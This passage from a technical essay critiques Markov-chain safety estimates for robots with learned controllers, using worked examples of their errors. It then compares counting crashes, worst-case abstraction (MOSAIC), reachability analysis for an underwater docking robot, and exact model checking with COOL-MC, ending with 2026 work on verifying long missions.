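Distance bands do not meet this condition. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in B2 whether it is driving towards the wall and into B3, or away from the wall and into B1. Its speed also matters, as does the layout of the room, because a dead end is harder to leave than the space beside a single box.

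The robot's past therefore contains information that the chain leaves out. A robot that entered B2 from B1 is probably still approaching something, while one that entered from B3 is probably moving away. An engineer can test for this without new recordings by splitting the counts for B2 according to the level the robot came from. If the two sets of frequencies clearly differ, the levels do not form a Markov chain.

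The chain's timing is also wrong. Suppose a robot drives at 0.25 metres per second and records its scanner readings five times a second, so it needs 20 steps to cross a one-metre band. The chain matches this average by giving the robot a 5% chance of leaving the band at each step. But if every exit leads inwards, the chain also gives it a 1 in 8,000 chance of crossing B1, B2 and B3 in three steps, which would require a speed of 5 metres per second.

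An invented example shows how large the effect on safety can be. Half the rooms a robot works in are harmless, and in the other half each approach to an obstacle ends in a crash with probability 0.2. An engineer records many runs, each lasting until the robot crashes or has made 10 approaches. The robot makes 10 approaches per run in a harmless room and about 4.5 on average in a dangerous one, so the overall crash rate is 0.062 per approach. The fitted chain applies this rate to every approach.

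| Approaches in the mission | True probability of survival | Prediction of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

At 10 approaches, the length of the recordings, the chain is nearly right, so checking it against the recorded runs would not reveal a problem. At 20 approaches, it is far too pessimistic. A robot that has survived 10 approaches is in a harmless room with probability 0.9, so it rarely crashes afterwards, but the chain keeps applying the same risk. For short missions, the chain is too optimistic, because the true risk at the first approach is 0.10.

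### Missions of random length

The mission chain causes a separate error by ending missions at random. If a robot has a 2% risk of crashing at every step, it survives a mission of exactly 50 steps with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. In the combined chain, the mission instead ends with probability 1/50 at each step, and the robot survives with probability

(0.98 × 0.02) / (1 − 0.98 × 0.98) = 0.49.

The difference arises because shortening a mission raises the probability of survival by more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. The robot survives 25 steps with probability 0.60 and 75 steps with probability 0.22, so an equal mix of the two missions has an average survival probability of 0.41, although the average length is still 50 steps. Random endings spread the lengths even more widely, and about 40% of the missions would end within 25 steps.

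The error almost disappears when crashes are rare. With a crash risk of 0.02% per step, both calculations give a survival probability of about 0.99. The error is therefore most serious for poor policies and very noisy conditions.

It is also easy to avoid. An analyst can replace the two mission states with a step counter. For missions of 50 steps and five risk levels, this gives at most 255 states. The analyst can also drop the mission chain and use the model checker to compute the probability of a crash within 50 steps.

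### Counting crashes directly

An engineer can estimate overall safety without a chain by calculating the fraction of runs that end without a crash. In the invented example with 26 runs, this gives 0.77, while the chain gives 0.81. The two differ mostly because the mean mission length included crashed runs. Dong and colleagues describe their own mean only as the expected mission length obtained from the testing data, without saying whether it includes crashed runs.

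The gap closes completely if the analyst treats "ended" as one more destination in the table of counts. Including the 26 starts, the robot arrived in N 1,010 times and left it 1,000 times, so 10 runs ended there. The same sum gives 10 endings in B. With x as the probability of surviving from N and y from B, the equations become

110x = 100y + 10
100y = 84x + 10,

and x = 20/26, exactly the recorded share.

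This happens because a chain fitted in this way to complete runs with the same starting level always reproduces the average number of visits to each level, and therefore also the share of runs that crash. For missions like the recorded ones, the chain can at best return the crash rate that the engineer could have counted from the runs.

Counting also comes with a standard margin of error. For 20 successes in 26 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.91. If there were no crashes in 300 runs, the number in the Liverpool experiments, the engineer could be 95% confident that the crash probability is below about 1%, whereas the chain would give a probability of exactly zero. The 1% bound does not depend on the Markov property. It requires only that the runs are independent and that the conditions match those in which the robot will work. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, however, takes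 about 3,000 runs without a crash.

The chain is more useful for questions about how danger develops over time, such as how long the robot takes to get from the critical situation back to N. An engineer could calculate many of these average times directly from the recordings, but with a chain each new question needs only a new formula.

A chain can also include evidence from hazard analysis, the study of how a system can fail and what the consequences would be. If separate braking tests show how often the robot fails to stop in the last metre, the analyst can enter that probability instead of a frequency based on a handful of crashes.

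Finally, an analyst can use the chain to predict the effects of changes. In the example with 26 runs, a brake that halved the crash probability in B would raise safety from 0.81 to 0.89, provided that its only other effect was to keep the robot in B a little more often. Doubling the mean mission length would lower safety to 0.67. Counting the recorded runs cannot give either figure, because none had such a brake or came from such missions. But these predictions depend entirely on the Markov property, and the example of the two kinds of room shows how wrong a chain can be when the analyst extends it to longer missions.

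### Predicting dependability in a new place

In the 2021 preprint, Dong and colleagues proposed using their noise experiment to predict how a robot would perform in a new environment. An engineer would estimate the disturbance level there and read the robot's dependability from the curves, "without actually collecting trajectories in there". They suggested that this could support the certification of robots for critical applications. The 2022 version instead presents the experiment as a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly noise affects the results, although its introduction keeps a softer claim about deployment.

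The disturbance level is a single number, and two places can share it while differing in almost every other way. In the example with two kinds of room, a robot always survives 10 approaches in a harmless room but survives them with probability 0.11 in a dangerous one, even if its scanner is equally noisy in both. Some disturbances also do not resemble sensor noise. A slipping wheel, for example, changes how the robot moves after a command but leaves the scanner's readings correct.

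The curves can still show which of two policies copes better with noise in the same test environment. Using them to predict performance in a new building would require evidence that the building resembles the test environment in the ways that matter. The most direct evidence would come from running the robot there.

### Keeping a range instead of an average

The risk-level chain gives wrong results because it replaces different behaviours with their average. An analyst can keep the whole range instead. In the example with two kinds of room, the crash probability per approach lies between 0 and 0.2, so the robot survives 20 approaches with a probability between 0.01 and 1. These limits contain the true value of 0.51 but are too wide to be useful. Dividing the rooms into finer groups would narrow them.

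In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) apply this principle to neural network controllers. Their program, MOSAIC, groups the continuous states into boxes, each with a lower and upper limit for every variable. It splits each box into pieces until the network selects the same action throughout each piece. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a new box that contains every state the system could reach from that piece. When the pieces of a box lead to different new boxes, the model includes all of them and the model checker assumes the worst one. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting failure probability is never lower than the true one.

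They tested the program on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. In both, a fault made the controller execute each action twice with probability 0.2. The analysis covered 7 time steps and took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum's model grew to about 225,000 abstract states.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random. In one test, the controller had to keep a ball bouncing. With a coarse abstraction made of rectangles, they could only show that the probability of failure within 20 steps was at most 0.63 for a wide range of starting positions and speeds. With octagons, which fitted the regions better, they proved that it was 0. The rectangles had lost information too, but the result was a loose bound rather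 than a misleading estimate.

These analyses reached between 6 and 20 steps within a three-hour time limit, while the Liverpool robot's training attempts could last more than 1,000 steps. The method also needs equations for the environment.

*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two later experiments, in a simulator and in a water tank, that used a method that is also conservative. The robot was a BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle whose learned controller steers it into a docking cage. The method starts with a small region of states that covers the possible sensor errors. For each step, it calculates a region containing every state the robot could reach next, and it accepts the starting region as safe if none of the later regions collides with the cage. To estimate the overall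 probability of failure, it weights the results for many starting regions by how likely the robot is to start in each.

Their calculation builds on an existing tool, POLAR, which approximates each unit of the network with a polynomial. Many ReLU units need no approximation, because their possible inputs are all negative or all positive. Skipping the approximation for these units reduced the mean computing time over 500 samples from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and made the regions tighter. With the original tool, errors accumulated so quickly that almost every starting region looked unsafe.

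In a separate test with 500 starting states, the method gave a more cautious estimate of reliability than ordinary sampling. This is expected, because a single dangerous state makes a whole region unsafe, even if the run that starts at the region's centre goes well. The overall estimate is still statistical because it depends on a sample of starting states. The main limitation given in the 2024 paper is that the method needs complete information about the robot's physics and the dynamics of its environment. The risk-level chain was attractive because it did not need this information.

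### Exact chains from discrete models

If the environment already has a finite model, an analyst can avoid merging states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get its action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. This builds the exact Markov chain that the policy produces in the model, with only the states the policy can reach.

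This saves a lot of memory. In one benchmark, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full decision process has about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm to analyse on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The chain for a trained policy has 29 million transitions, and Storm could analyse it. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain has almost 3 million states, and the analysis failed.

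COOL-MC can also merge states while keeping the range of behaviours. In a taxi benchmark, Gross and colleagues grouped several fuel levels, as if the taxi had an inaccurate fuel gauge. The merged policy may take any action the original would take at one of those levels, and the model checker calculates the best and worst results.

Even an exact result depends on how the model was built. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a model with 717 states built by clustering about 17,000 patient records. In this model, patients survive with probability 0.8751 under the learned policy, the highest probability any policy can achieve. Further analysis revealed a weakness in the policy, in that the most influential input in 93.4% of the states was the amount of fluid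 the patient had received in the previous four hours, rather than a measure of the patient's condition.

The sepsis model has the same weakness as the Liverpool chain, because it merges different cases and estimates its probabilities from records. Gross acknowledges that clustering loses clinical detail and that the records reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012. The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the model but could be wrong for patients.

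In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) used COOL-MC to check small, untrained networks whose weights a language model had written. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability of completing their tasks. Six of them controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs. When Gross changed the task to three jobs, four still always succeeded and two always failed. Checking the two-job task could not have revealed this, because the failures occur in states that come after the second job. The largest model checked had 16,496 states.

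| Method | What it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Counting crashes | Independent runs in realistic conditions | A crash probability with a confidence interval |
| Risk-level chain | Recorded runs and a definition of the levels | Estimates of many properties, with errors in either direction |
| Worst-case abstraction | The network and equations for the environment | A proven upper limit on failure over a few steps |
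| Reachable regions | The network, the dynamics and the likelihood of each start | A safety check for each starting region and a statistical estimate overall |
| COOL-MC | A complete discrete model | Probabilities that are exact for that model |

### Verification over many steps in 2026

Methods across the field commonly need a model of the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that check a single decision from those that check a whole sequence of decisions. Tools for single decisions are the most mature, but a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail over a long mission as small errors accumulate.

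For whole sequences, Marzari and colleagues identify scalability as the main obstacle and note that the field still lacks standard benchmarks. Most methods also assume known dynamics or a good approximation of them. Rare failures over long missions remain an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

Sampling is one way to analyse a policy without equations for the environment. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses it for policies with a memory. Such a policy can respond differently to the same sensor reading depending on what happened before, so even a chain that included the robot's position, speed and heading would leave out that memory.

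Marzari and Marchesini's method runs the policy to collect memory states that occur and trains a classifier to recognise similar ones. For a given sensor reading, it then estimates how many of the plausible memory states lead to an undesired action, with a margin of error and a confidence level that the user chooses. They criticise an earlier method for assuming full knowledge of the environment and deterministic transitions, which complex tasks rarely allow. Their estimate covers one decision at a time, so an engineer would still need recorded missions or a model of the environment to turn it into the probability of a crash.
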